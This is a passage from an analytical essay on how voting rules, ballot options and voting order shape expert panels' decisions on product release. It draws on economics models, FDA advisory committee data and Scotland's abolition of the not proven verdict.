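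When release requires three of nine votes, honest voting, in which each member follows her own sign, is an equilibrium. If a member's sign is unfavourable and her vote is decisive, only two of the nine signs are favourable. The odds that the product is safe are then 1 to 32, which is too low even for these members. This result is more hopeful than the one under sincere voting, where members with so low a threshold would vote for every product. Their votes still carry information here because each member considers when her vote counts. But the three-vote bar is the rule the members prefer, and it releases 62% of unsafe products.

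Higher bars do worse still. The table gives the equilibrium for each, together with the rule that Kattwinkel and Winter's analysis points to.

| Release if the votes for it number | Members with an unfavourable sign who vote for release | Unsafe products released | Safe products held back | Decision maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | 0% | 62.3% | 0.8% | 0.18 |
| at least 4 | 19% | 66.1% | 1.5% | 0.16 |
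| at least 5 | 59% | 92.9% | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| at least 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 to 8, but not 9 | 0% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 0.29 |

When release requires six or more votes, every member votes to release every product. A regulator who distrusted this panel and required unanimity would get a unanimous vote every time, and so would learn nothing about the products from the votes.

The last rule works because it gives members a second case in which their vote is pivotal, though it looks perverse to refuse a product that all nine experts support. Suppose there are 19,683 safe products and as many unsafe ones (a number that keeps the counts whole), and a member has an unfavourable sign.

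In one case where a member's vote decides the outcome, three of the other eight signs are favourable. This happens for 448 of the safe products and 3,584 of the unsafe ones. A false vote for release would bring the count to four and release all of them. She values a safe release at 16 and counts an unsafe one as a loss of 1, so she would gain $16\times448-3{,}584=3{,}584$ by voting falsely.

In the other case, all eight colleagues have favourable signs, which happens for 256 safe products and 2 unsafe ones. If she votes honestly against release, the count stays at eight and the panel releases the product. A false vote for release raises the count to nine, and the panel does not release it. That would leave her worse off by $16\times256-2=4{,}094$. She does not know which case she is in, and the possible loss outweighs the gain, so she votes honestly. The same comparison also favours honesty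 for a member with a favourable sign.

The decision maker now refuses 2.6% of safe products, ones she could be almost certain were safe, but a product with three favourable signs no longer passes. Kattwinkel and Winter prove that a best rule always has this interval form, releasing products whose vote count falls between a lower and an upper limit, with at most a lottery at the two limits. In the example, the exact optimum releases a product with four votes 96% of the time, which raises the payoff only from 0.291 to 0.293. If members and the decision maker disagree only slightly, a lottery at the lower limit may be enough. When the decision maker's threshold is high enough, any best rule that uses the votes at all must refuse products with the most votes.

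Kattwinkel and Winter recount a precedent from Talmudic law, under which a court that unanimously found a defendant guilty in a capital case had to acquit.

A regulator would struggle to commit to such a rule. After nine votes for release, the odds that the drug is safe are 512 to 1, so she has a strong reason to break her word and approve it. If members expect her to do that, they no longer have a reason to vote honestly. She would also have to explain to patients why she turned down the best-supported drug of the year.

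She must also know roughly how strongly the members lean towards release. Under the 4-to-8 rule, the members of this panel vote honestly as long as their $H/B$ lies between about 1/19 and 1/5. If they lean more strongly, members with unfavourable signs start voting for release again. If they lean less, members with favourable signs start voting against release, for fear of raising the count to nine.

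Collusion is a more serious weakness. Suppose the members agree that one of them will always vote against release and the other eight will always vote for it, so that everything passes with eight votes. No member wants to break this agreement, because a ninth vote in favour would cause a refusal and a second vote against would change nothing. By the members' own values, releasing everything is better than voting honestly under the 4-to-8 rule. They can do better still if they share their signs before voting and produce eight votes whenever at least three signs are favourable. The decision maker is then back at 0.18. Kattwinkel and Winter cite Ali and Bohren (2019), who find that banning deliberation can help a decision maker when extra votes can count against release. On an expert panel, such a ban would also prevent the discussion that provides much of the panel's value.

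A developer that controls only one member can do nearly as much damage by having that member always vote against release. If the other eight know this, they know that the votes for release can never reach nine, so they face an ordinary threshold of four votes. They then vote for release on about half of their unfavourable signs. The panel releases 90% of unsafe products, and the decision maker's payoff falls to 0.05.

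The proof also assumes that the signs are independent and that sufficiently bad evidence would change the members' minds. Neither assumption holds when everyone reads one file that is right 80% of the time. Even if the members were certain that the file was unfavourable, the odds of safety would be 1 to 4, far above their limit of 1 to 16, so nothing in the file could make them want a refusal. Unanimity is more common with a shared file. If the members vote according to their own reading of it, refusing at nine votes would reject 8.3% of safe products instead of 2.6%.

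These conditions make the interval rule hard to recommend for a real panel. The first four rows of the table are more useful. They show that when members lean this strongly toward release and respond to the rule, a stricter bar makes a binding vote worse for the decision maker.

One consideration on the other side is that the developer supplies much of the evidence, which these models take as given. How much it supplies depends on whom it has to persuade. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, models a lobbyist who wants approval in every case and can run any public study at no cost, but must disclose the result. Members can then pay for more research of their own. Akkar proves that the best arrangement is to let the most demanding member decide alone, because this blocks no good policies, lets through the fewest bad ones and spares members the cost of their own research.

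In the simplest case, the deciding member does no research of her own, and the lobbyist designs a study that clears every safe product and as many unsafe ones as her threshold allows. If safe and unsafe products are equally common, the study can clear a quarter of the unsafe ones when she requires an 80% probability of safety, and two thirds when she requires only 60%. Akkar notes that earlier work by Alonso and Câmara favoured unanimity for a similar reason, since the most demanding member then decides the outcome. So a strict rule may improve the evidence that reaches the panel even as it makes the votes less informative. It helps less when every member leans towards release, because even the most demanding member is then less demanding than the decision maker. The model also does not cover a developer who can bury an unwelcome study.

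### Advisory votes, where the decision maker chooses what persuades her

With an advisory vote, the decision maker does not commit to following the result and releases the product only if the count persuades her. Wong and colleagues study when such a vote can inform her decision. In their model, the members consider wrongly releasing a product and wrongly withholding it equally bad, while the decision maker considers wrongly releasing it worse. Without advice, she would not release it. There is always an equilibrium in which she ignores the panel, so the question is whether there is also one in which some counts persuade her to release and others do not.

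Each member has a score, as in the model of Di Tillio and colleagues, and votes for release if it clears a cutoff. At the cutoff she is undecided, which means that if her vote is pivotal, the odds of safety given her borderline score and the other eight votes are exactly even. The decision maker sees a vote for release in place of that borderline score. So when exactly $k$ members vote for release, she faces odds of

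$$\frac{\text{factor by which a vote for release multiplies the odds}}{\text{factor by which a borderline score multiplies the odds}}.$$

Raising $k$ changes both parts. Members lower their cutoffs, so each vote for release means less, which Wong and colleagues call the strategic effect. But the borderline score also becomes less favorable, so the odds are divided by a smaller number and rise. This reflects what they call the consensus effect, which arises because the decision maker is now hearing from more members. They prove that the consensus effect outweighs the strategic effect if the scores satisfy a technical condition, which normally distributed noise meets and exponentially distributed noise just fails.

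It follows that if a decision maker can be persuaded in an equilibrium where she requires $k$ votes, she can also be persuaded in one where she requires $k+1$. It also follows that the panel can pass on information if and only if a unanimous vote could persuade her. Wong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why so many institutions press their committees for consensus.

Earlier work reached different results, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its coarser evidence. When a member can see only a favourable or an unfavourable sign, the borderline evidence at any bar above a simple majority is always the unfavourable sign, so it cannot get worse as the bar rises. Only the strategic effect remains, and each additional vote required makes a count that meets the bar less persuasive.

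The nine-member panel shows both patterns. The middle column uses the two signs from the running example. The last column uses normally distributed scores, with the noise set so that a member relying on her score alone would be right two times in three.

| Votes that trigger release | Odds of safety at that count, two signs | Odds of safety at that count, graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
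| 6 | 3.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 8 | 2.4 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 9 | 2.2 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |

When members give graded scores under a unanimity rule, each vote for release multiplies the odds by only 1.16, while a borderline score multiplies them by 0.30, a ratio of about 3.8. The numbers in both columns are far smaller than the 512 to 1 that nine honest favourable signs would justify. A regulator who has made it known that only a unanimous panel will persuade her should treat a 9 to 0 vote as fairly weak evidence.

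Most real evidence comes in degrees, which makes the last column more relevant. Wong and colleagues also examine intermediate cases, with four possible signs and 21 members. In these cases, persuasiveness rises and falls in a sawtooth as the required count grows, and approaches the smooth pattern as the signs become finer.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in what a larger panel can achieve. With two signs, Gradwohl and Feddersen (2018) showed that no panel with an odd number of members, whatever its size, can persuade a decision maker who would still refuse after two favourable signs. In the example, this applies to any decision maker whose $H/B$ is above 4. Levit and Malenko (2011), writing about shareholders' non-binding votes, and Battaglini (2017), writing about petitions and protests, also found that a large enough conflict of interest prevents a group of any size from conveying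 information. Levit and Malenko found that communication improves if the decision maker risks punishment for rejecting a proposal that was good for the voters.

Reaching the ceiling of 4 takes an unusual arrangement in which one member votes for release whatever her sign, the other eight vote honestly, and the decision maker releases the product at six votes. Five favourable signs out of eight then give odds of 4 to 1, better than any count in the middle column. Because the eight honest voters form a panel of even size, a pivotal member with an unfavourable sign is exactly undecided and has no reason to vote dishonestly.

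With normally distributed scores there is no ceiling, because a bad enough score can be arbitrarily strong evidence against release. A large enough panel can persuade anyone. For the decision maker with $H/B=9$, nine members are too few, and it takes about 130 under unanimity. Adding members does not help if she uses a simple majority, because a one-vote margin gives odds of 2 to 1 regardless of panel size.

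Feddersen and Pesendorfer called unanimity inferior, while Wong and colleagues find that it can be the only rule that works. The two results concern different questions. Feddersen and Pesendorfer fix the rule in advance and compare how often different rules lead to wrong decisions. Wong and colleagues let the decision maker act as she likes after seeing the votes, which rules out any voting threshold she would not want to follow.

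Suppose the decision-maker thinks a false release is three times as bad as a false hold, and the nine members have graded scores. Of the five vote counts in the table, only a unanimous vote is enough for her to release. She then releases 73% of safe products and 19% of unsafe ones. If a safe release is worth 1 to her and an unsafe one is worth -3, her average payoff is 0.08, slightly better than the 0 she would get by refusing everything. With a simple majority rule, she would make fewer errors of both kinds, 14.5% each, and her average payoff would be 0.21. But she can get this only if she commits to the majority rule before the vote. Otherwise she will refuse after a 5 to 4 vote, because the odds that the product is safe are then 2 to 1 and she needs at least 3 to 1, and the members will know this when they vote.

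## Adding limited testing as an option between release and refusal

A decision maker who needs odds of 3 to 1 to release and gets 2 to 1 from her panel might do better to learn more through limited testing than to refuse. But once testing is an option, the panel needs a rule for combining three kinds of vote into one recommendation, and sensible rules can give different results from the same votes.

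### How the ballot can decide the result

Suppose four of the nine members of the painkiller panel favour full release, three favour limited testing and two favour refusal. Under plurality rule, the option with the most votes wins, so the panel recommends full release even though five members wanted something more cautious.

The median rule orders the votes from most to least cautious and takes the middle one, which here is the fifth of nine, a vote for limited testing. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the median is the only option that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. Here, seven members think testing is not too permissive and five think it is not too cautious.

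The panel could also take two separate votes, each requiring a two-thirds majority of six. Seven members support "at least limited testing", so that vote passes, but only four support "full release", so the result is limited testing. Dietrich and List call such rules quantile rules, because they select the choice at a fixed position when members' choices are ordered from most to least cautious. With a threshold of six, that is the fourth choice from the cautious end, because six members support going at least that far.

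If the ballot offers only yes or no, the three members who favour testing have to choose between release and refusal, both of which they like less. With a two-thirds bar, the product is released if at least two of them vote yes and refused otherwise. The same nine opinions can therefore lead to release, testing or refusal, depending on the ballot and the rule.

### Exaggeration and cycles

Under plurality rule, the two members who favour refusal would do better to vote for testing, which they prefer to full release. Testing would then win by five votes to four, so the panel's recommendation depends on whether the two members notice this.

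The median rule removes such opportunities if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With three options, this only requires that nobody ranks limited testing last. A member who favours full release is already on the permissive side of the median, so a more cautious vote can only move the median away from her favourite, and she cannot vote for anything more permissive. A member who gets her favourite has nothing to gain. The same reasoning applies on the cautious side.

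Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules with this property. He assumed that members report only their favourite option, that the rule treats them alike and that it never picks an option everyone likes less than another. Every such rule takes the median of the real votes plus some fixed votes that nobody casts. The pair of two-thirds votes is one of these rules, because it gives the same result as adding two fixed votes for refusal to the nine real votes and taking the median of the eleven.

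A captured member in effect casts a fixed vote for full release, and a fixed vote for refusal cancels it. If two of the nine members are captured and the decision maker adds two fixed votes for refusal, the result is the median of the seven honest votes.

Moulin's result assumes that each member's favourite option is fixed. But a member who considers when her vote would be pivotal may conclude that the product is safer than her own evidence suggests, and change her favourite option as a result. So the median rule protects against members exaggerating what they want, but it does not guarantee that they vote by their own evidence.

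If some members do rank testing last, the majorities can form a cycle. Suppose the two members who favour refusal think a small test would expose patients to risk and teach little, so they prefer full release to testing. Suppose also that the three who favour testing prefer refusal to full release. Full release then beats testing by six votes to three, testing beats refusal by seven to two, and refusal beats full release by five to four. Whatever the panel recommends, a majority would prefer something else. If the chair has the panel vote on two options first and then on the winner against the third, the option she saves for last wins.

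A panel that chooses testing must also settle the details, and Dietrich and List show that taking the median of each detail separately can give contradictory answers. Suppose three members propose tests on 100 patients for ten months, 300 patients for three months and 200 patients for eight months. The median number of patients is 200 and the median length is eight months, which makes 1,600 patient-months, but the median of the members' own totals (1,000, 900 and 1,600) is 1,000. The panel can avoid this by voting only on the number of patients and the length, then calculating the total.

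### When every vote moves up one step

The median also resists extreme votes. Dietrich and List recall an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which about 800 people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. If a few people had guessed a million pounds, the median would not have changed. But if everyone had guessed 10% higher, the median would have been 10% higher too.

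A shared lean towards release has the same effect on a panel. Suppose it moves every vote up one step, so that members who would have voted for refusal now vote for testing, and those who would have voted for testing now vote for full release. The votes become seven for full release, two for testing and none for refusal.

| Rule | Original votes (4, 3, 2) | Every vote one step up (7, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
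| Plurality | Full release | Full release |
| Median | Limited testing | Full release |
| Six votes needed for each step | Limited testing | Full release |
| Eight votes needed for each step | Refusal | Limited testing |
| Six for testing, eight for full release | Limited testing | Limited testing |

The two-thirds bar no longer prevents full release. Requiring eight votes for each step would correct the leaning panel but would make an honest one refuse. In this example, the best choice is a higher bar for full release than for testing, because a mistaken test usually does less harm than a mistaken full release. The bars still have to match how strongly the panel leans, and members who know the rule may adjust their votes to it.

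The median vote is more likely to be right when members' errors fall on both sides of the correct option than when they all fall on one side. Morreau, in *Democracy without Enlightenment*, proves a version of the jury theorem for panels that assign grades and take the median, and sets out how competent the individual graders must be. Suppose a product ought to go to limited testing, and each member independently votes for testing with probability 35%, full release 35% and refusal 30%. Each member is more likely to be wrong than right, but the errors fall on both sides, and the median of nine votes is testing 73% of the time. If a shared lean toward release turns every refusal vote into a vote for testing and every testing vote into one for full release, the median is full release 90% of the time. With a larger panel, the median would be right more often in the first case and less often in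 the second.

A decision maker who knows how the panel leans can do better by weighting the votes. Britto, in *Committee Decision Making*, considers committees that must accept or reject, but whose members vote using several categories, such as "highly recommend" and "recommend with reservation". He shows that if members judge independently, the best method is to give each category a weight, add up the weights of the votes and compare the total with a benchmark. *Optimal decision rules for fixed-size committees in polychotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Paroush, 2001) extends the theory of optimal rules to decisions with more than two options.

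The weight of each type of vote depends on how often members cast it for safe products and how often for unsafe ones. Suppose an unbiased member votes for full release, testing and refusal with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20% when the product is safe, and 20%, 30% and 50% when it is unsafe. A vote for full release then multiplies the odds of safety by 2.5, a vote for testing leaves them unchanged, and a vote for refusal divides them by 2.5. If the odds were even before the vote, the original four votes for full release, three for testing and two for refusal raise them to 6.25 to 1.

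If every vote has moved up a step, a vote for full release could come from a member who would otherwise have voted for testing, so each one multiplies the odds by only 1.6. A vote for testing comes from a member who would otherwise have refused, so each one multiplies the odds by 0.4. Seven votes for full release and two for testing therefore give odds of 4.3 to 1. A decision maker who did not know about the lean would calculate odds of 610 to 1 from the same ballots. If she knows about it, she can correct nearly all of that error, although she still can't tell which of the seven release votes came from members with doubts.

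### When a limited test is worth its cost

Take a product with a 10% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it brings a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 20 if it is not, so immediate release is worth $0.9-2=-1.1$ on average. Refusal is worth 0. A limited test costs 0.1, wrongly flags 10% of safe products and catches a share $d$ of unsafe ones. If the decision maker releases the product when it passes, testing is worth

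$$0.9\times0.9\times1-0.1\times(1-d)\times20-0.1=2d-1.29.$$

This is positive only if $d$ is above 0.645, so the test must catch at least about 65% of unsafe products to be better than refusal. If it catches half of them and she trusts it, the average payoff is −0.29, and she would do better to refuse without testing. If it catches 90%, the average payoff is 0.51.

A test is most useful when the evidence is neither very good nor very bad. The 90% test is better than refusal when the chance that the product is unsafe is below about 28%, and better than immediate release when that chance is above about 1.1%. In the nine-member example with two signs, even prior odds and honest votes, testing is the best choice after six or seven votes for release. Without the option to test, the decision maker would refuse after six votes and release after seven.

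The option to test doubles her average payoff, from 0.11 to 0.22 per product. It also reduces both errors, whereas changing the number of votes required reduced one only by increasing the other. The share of safe products that reach full release rises from 38% to 60%, while the share of unsafe ones falls from 0.8% to 0.5%.

These gains depend on the test finding problems that the panel could have missed. If the panel missed heart damage that appears only in the second year, a three-month test would miss it too, however well it detects other side effects. So the 90% catch rate has to apply to the dangers that remain after the panel has read the file.

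Testing also changes how a member's private interest affects her vote. Suppose she receives a private gain, measured on the same scale, whenever the product reaches full release. At a 10% risk, with only release and refusal available, she prefers release once her gain exceeds 1.1. If the 90% test is also available, she prefers immediate release only once her gain exceeds about 8.9. The product has an 82% chance of passing the test, so by voting for testing she keeps most of her expected gain and avoids most of the harm. A member with a moderate interest therefore votes for testing, as the decision maker would want. The testing option works less well if she would lose the gain through delay, for example because a rival is about to launch.

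Members' bias toward the developer does more harm when the product is riskier. At a 40% risk, the decision maker should refuse, because testing would lose her 0.36 on average. But a member whose private gain exceeds about 0.6 would vote to test. The panel then tests products it should have refused, though each such mistake loses her far less than immediate release, which would lose her 7.4 on average.

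The quality of the test also affects whether majority votes can cycle. With the same costs and false-alarm rate, a member ranks testing last only if she thinks it catches fewer than about a fifth of unsafe products and she is nearly undecided between release and refusal. Members are therefore more likely to have single-peaked preferences when they agree that the test is informative.

### Tests that cannot be undone and approvals that nobody revisits

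The calculations so far assume that an unsafe product that fails its test causes no loss beyond the 0.1 cost of testing. If a share $s$ of the full harm occurs during the test and cannot be reversed, the payoff for the 90% test and a 10% risk becomes $0.51-1.8s$, so testing is better than refusal only if $s$ is below about 28%. Giving a painkiller to a thousand patients would usually meet this condition, but releasing a few self-spreading organisms might not. A developer that stages access to an AI model can withdraw it from trial users, but not from someone who has copied its files. If all the harm occurs during the test, the payoff is −1.29, which is worse than immediate release because the test adds its own cost without preventing any harm.

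A test can also fail because nobody acts on its results. Suppose the decision maker reviews the results only some of the time, and the product goes into full use when she doesn't. The 90% test is then better than refusal only if she reviews the results at least 70% of the time. If permission expires unless she renews it, a review rate of about 16% is enough, because a missed review then only wastes the test and forgoes the benefit of a safe product. When the FDA grants accelerated approval to a cancer drug before a trial has confirmed its benefit, it takes the risk that nobody will act on the trial's results.

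The default also matters when the panel votes again after the test. If five members want to withdraw the product and four want to keep it, neither side has the six votes that a two-thirds rule requires. The product stays in use if the rule applies to withdrawal, but is withdrawn if the rule applies to continued use. A decision maker who wants the first vote to authorise only a test should therefore set an expiry date and require the panel to vote again for full release.

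### The FDA removes a conditional yes

Until May 2010, members of the FDA's medical device panels could vote to recommend approval, find the device "approvable with conditions" or find it not approvable. Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie reproduce the ballot's wording in *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees*. The conditions could include education for doctors or patients, label changes or further analysis of existing data. The middle option was therefore a qualified yes that did not necessarily involve limited testing.

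On 1 May 2010, advisory panels at the FDA's device centre stopped voting on approval and its conditions, according to the agency's *Summary of Changes to CDRH’s Advisory Committee Process* (2010). They voted instead on whether the device was safe, whether it was effective and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The agency explained that panel discussions had not always matched the final vote, and that it wanted members to address scientific questions within their expertise rather than regulatory ones.

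There is a case for this change when members lean towards release. A member can answer a question about safety more directly from the evidence, while a question about approval also requires her to weigh the two errors. Asking about safety can therefore leave that weighing to the decision maker, although the third question returns much of it to the members.

Separate questions can also make support look broader than it is. Suppose that on a nine-member panel, three members think a device is both safe and effective, three think it is safe but ineffective, and three think it is effective but unsafe. The panel votes 6 to 3 that the device is safe and 6 to 3 that it is effective, but only three members think it is both. Dietrich and List give a similar example with three linked claims about the climate. The question on benefits and risks can reveal the problem if members base their answers on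 their overall view.

Members sometimes recommend approval even when they find the evidence insufficient. Gulfo and colleagues describe a 1998 panel on the antibiotic Synercid. The panel voted 7 to 3 that the developer had not demonstrated safety and effectiveness for treating infections with a bacterium resistant to the drug vancomycin. It then voted 9 to 1 to recommend approval for that use. Most members apparently thought that a false hold would be worse than a false release. The FDA would not have learned this from a vote on safety and effectiveness alone.

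Gibbs and Gibbs (2018), in *PMA Advisory Panels*, compared 37 device panels held before the 2010 change with 52 held after it, through 2016. The average share of yes votes, excluding abstentions, rose from 71% to 80%. If the change had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time ($p=0.14$), so the evidence for a real increase is weak.

The questions before and after the change also differed. The 80% is an average over the three new questions, with 86% voting yes on safety, 78% on effectiveness and 75% on whether benefits outweigh risks. The last question is closest to the old one about approval, and its yes share is only four percentage points higher than the old one's. Because there were so few panels and they differed so much, the standard error of that comparison is about seven points.

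Gibbs and Gibbs treat the old vote as a single question about approval and do not report how many yes votes came with conditions. If conditional votes counted as yes, some of the old 71% came from members who would not have approved the device as it stood. The comparison therefore can't show how those members would have voted without the middle option.

At the same time, the FDA also introduced electronic ballots so that members voted without seeing one another's votes, set aside an hour for uninterrupted panel deliberation, and had its own reviewers present their disagreements. Gibbs and Gibbs add that the agency may have started sending stronger applications to panels. The 2010 change is therefore at best weak evidence about the effect of removing a conditional option.

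### Scotland removes a second form of acquittal

Scottish juries used to have 15 members and three possible verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. Eight votes were enough to convict. "Not proven" had the same legal effect as "not guilty", so jurors had three options but only two possible outcomes. Jurors often used it when they thought the accused was probably guilty but the prosecution had not proved it.

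The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the not proven verdict and raised the majority needed for conviction. A jury of 14 or 15 now needs ten votes to convict, a jury of 13 needs nine and a jury of 12 needs eight. If fewer jurors vote to convict, the jury must acquit. The Scottish Parliament passed the bill on 17 September 2025, and it became law on 30 October. Both changes apply to new trials from 1 January 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025).

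Justice Secretary Angela Constance explained why she wanted to make both changes together in *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Bill*, a letter to a parliamentary committee (Constance, 2024). She gave the example of a jury with seven votes for guilty, five for not guilty and three for not proven. Under the old system, that jury would acquit. With two verdicts and a simple majority, it would convict if just one of the three jurors who had chosen not proven switched to guilty. With the new requirement of ten votes, all three would have to switch.

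The best study of the old verdict is the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, a set of mock trials held in 2018. The researchers showed 64 juries, with 863 jurors in total, a video of about an hour of a rape or assault trial with deliberately balanced evidence. The juries then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. The researchers varied the number of verdicts available, the size of the jury and whether it needed a simple majority or unanimity.

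After deliberation, 22% of jurors who could choose between guilty, not guilty and not proven favoured guilty, compared with 31% of those who could choose only guilty or not guilty. The difference existed before deliberation (28% and 38%). Not proven drew votes from both other verdicts, but mostly from not guilty, which 14% of jurors favoured when they had three options and 69% when they had two. Juries with three options used not proven for 24 of their 26 acquittals. In real Scottish trials in 2017–18, it made up only 17% of acquittals, perhaps because the evidence was less often so balanced.

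The juries' final verdicts did not show the same effect. Four of the 32 juries that could choose among three verdicts convicted, compared with three of the 32 that had two. With so few juries, the study could have detected only a large difference. Fewer individual jurors favoured guilty when the jury had to be unanimous (20%) than when a simple majority was enough (32%). This may reflect a tendency to join the majority, since most juries began with a majority for acquittal.

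Jackson, Curley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, combined ten mock trials with 1,778 jurors, including the two from the Scottish study, and found that the odds of a juror voting to convict were about 40% lower with three verdicts than with two. A juror with a 60% chance of voting guilty with two verdicts would have about a 47% chance with three. Results varied between trials, and in one of them more jurors convicted with three verdicts.

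The cause is less certain. Jurors may choose the middle verdict as a compromise, or the word "proven" may draw their attention to weaknesses in the prosecution's case. One experiment that Jackson and colleagues review supports the second explanation. Jurors choosing only between "proven" and "not proven" convicted about as rarely as those with all three Scottish verdicts, and significantly less often than those choosing between guilty and not guilty. A panel that offers "safety not yet demonstrated" may therefore get fewer votes for release because of the wording as well as the extra choice.

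Scotland made both changes together, so it will be hard to separate their effects using its conviction rate. To see why, suppose that jurors vote independently and that the 40% reduction in the odds is accurate.

| Chance that a juror votes guilty with two verdicts | Convictions, three verdicts, 8 of 15 | Convictions, two verdicts, 8 of 15 | Convictions, two verdicts, 10 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
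| 50% | 16% | 50% | 15% |
| 60% | 42% | 79% | 40% |
| 70% | 75% | 95% | 72% |

Abolishing the middle verdict alone would greatly increase convictions in these balanced cases, but also raising the bar for conviction brings them back almost exactly to the old level. If Scotland's conviction rate stays about the same, both changes may have had little effect, or their large effects may have cancelled out. Real jurors influence one another, so the actual numbers will differ.

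Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2025), in *Beyond doubt*, note that there is no direct evidence, from experiments or from practice elsewhere, on the new majority rule, either alone or combined with two verdicts. They also report that mock jurors used the not proven verdict to end their deliberations early. A divided panel could be tempted to use limited testing in the same way, although testing, unlike a not proven verdict, produces new evidence.

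Better evidence may come from real juries. The Act lets Scotland's most senior judge allow researchers to study what jurors say and how they vote. Scottish Legal News' *Spectre of juryless trials returns to Scotland* reports that the government has awarded Ipsos a £300,000 contract to study real deliberations in rape and attempted rape cases.

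## How the order, secrecy and wording of a vote change its result

Until the summer of 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees voted in turn. The chair called on each member, who gave her name, her vote and, if she wished, her reasons. Since August 2007, all members have voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons, and they explain their votes only after the count. The FDA said it made the change because early voters might sway later ones.

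### How voting in turn can mislead

Suppose the nine panel members weigh the two errors equally, have not discussed the product, and each want their own vote to be right. The first member to vote follows her own sign. So does the second, if we assume that a member who finds the odds even follows her own sign. If both vote for release, the third will too, even if her own sign is unfavourable, because their two favourable signs outweigh her one. The fourth member therefore learns nothing from the third's vote and also votes for release whatever her own sign, a pattern economists call herding.

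In this example, all nine members vote the same way on 56% of products when they vote one after another, compared with 2.6% when they vote simultaneously. A 9 to 0 sequential vote for release gives odds of only 4 to 1 that the product is safe, because only the first two votes carry any information. The same result in a simultaneous vote gives odds of 512 to 1.

Even a slight shared lean toward release makes this much worse. If members' thresholds are just below 50%, they prefer release whenever the odds are even, so a single vote for release at the start is enough to make every later member vote the same way. Under simple majority, this panel releases 43% of unsafe products when members vote in turn and 14.5% when they vote at once. If the developer has captured the first voter and the others do not know it, every product passes nine to none.

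Real panels spend most of a day discussing the product before they vote, which should weaken herding. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) estimated how much members follow earlier votes, using 10,466 FDA votes cast between 1996 and 2014. Unanimous results fell from 48% to 29% after the FDA switched from sequential to simultaneous voting. Because experts may also agree when the evidence is clear, the researchers fitted a model in which some members rely on their own assessment and others also weigh the votes already cast. They used the simultaneous votes to estimate how much members agree without seeing each other's votes, and the order of the sequential votes to estimate how much they followed one another.

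By this estimate, about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes, in which the member would otherwise have voted the other way. Temporary members were more likely to be influenced than regular ones (55% against 38%). Even a few herd votes can produce many unanimous results. In the study's simulations, herding alone adds 14 to 17 percentage points to the share of unanimous votes, close to the observed 19 points.

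### Broader discussions

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, gives a different explanation for much of the same fall. It uses transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 at which FDA panels voted on a particular drug or device. Unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjustment for differences in the products, questions and panels.

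The researchers argue that a member who expects to hear her colleagues vote can stay passive during the discussion, since she will learn their views anyway. If everyone votes at once, she has to ask them beforehand. To test this, the researchers used a program that places words in a 100-dimensional space, with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely the words spoken at each meeting were spread. After the switch to simultaneous voting, the spread grew by about 3% per dimension on average. Members also addressed more of their questions to a colleague by name and shared the speaking time more equally.

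Meetings with broader discussions had fewer unanimous votes, and the researchers estimate that broader discussion accounts for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. The remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This does not rule out herding, because the remaining effect is nearly as large as the effect through discussion but is estimated imprecisely. Products that divide experts may also give them more to talk about, in which case broad discussion is partly a result of disagreement.

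Herding and discussion lead to different predictions, most clearly about the member who votes first. If herding were the only cause, she would vote the same way under either procedure, because she has nobody to follow. If discussion matters, she too should vote differently after the switch. Herding also predicts that members who vote later will conform more. Newham and Midjord found a small effect of this kind in a simple regression, but it was only weakly significant.

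Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, found herding plausible but limited. In their smaller sample, unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36%, while the share with a majority of at least three quarters hardly changed (69% and 71%). We would expect this if a few dissenters had been joining majorities that would have won without them. At a 2003 meeting on the lung drug Ariflo, for example, one member thought the answer to a question should be no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far".

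### Fewer safety problems, and what else changed

The *Management Science* study also followed 215 new drugs that panels recommended and the FDA approved. Manufacturers or the FDA later withdrew 6 of the 70 drugs from before the switch (8.6%) and 5 of the 145 from after it (3.4%) for safety or effectiveness reasons. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, the share that later received one fell from 33% to 9%. Panels recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it, so a higher rejection rate does not explain these declines. Nobody can say whether false holds changed, because drugs that panels reject seldom reach the market.

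After the researchers adjusted for the shorter time that recent drugs had been on sale, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant, and the switch may not explain even that. The study's figures imply that the FDA put a boxed warning on 39% of these drugs at approval before the switch and on 53% after it. Better discussions may have exposed the risks in time, or the agency may have become quicker to attach warnings after the Vioxx scandal of 2004, regardless of what its panels did.

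A before-and-after comparison cannot establish whether the switch caused the changes, because every committee switched at once, leaving no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its limits on conflicts of interest, and in 2010 it changed the questions for device panels. The results on unanimity and discussion persisted when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the switch, and when they looked at panels where most members had served both before and after it. These checks make a change in membership an unlikely explanation, but they do less to rule out a change in the agency's own caution.

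### When "yes" meant "yes, but"

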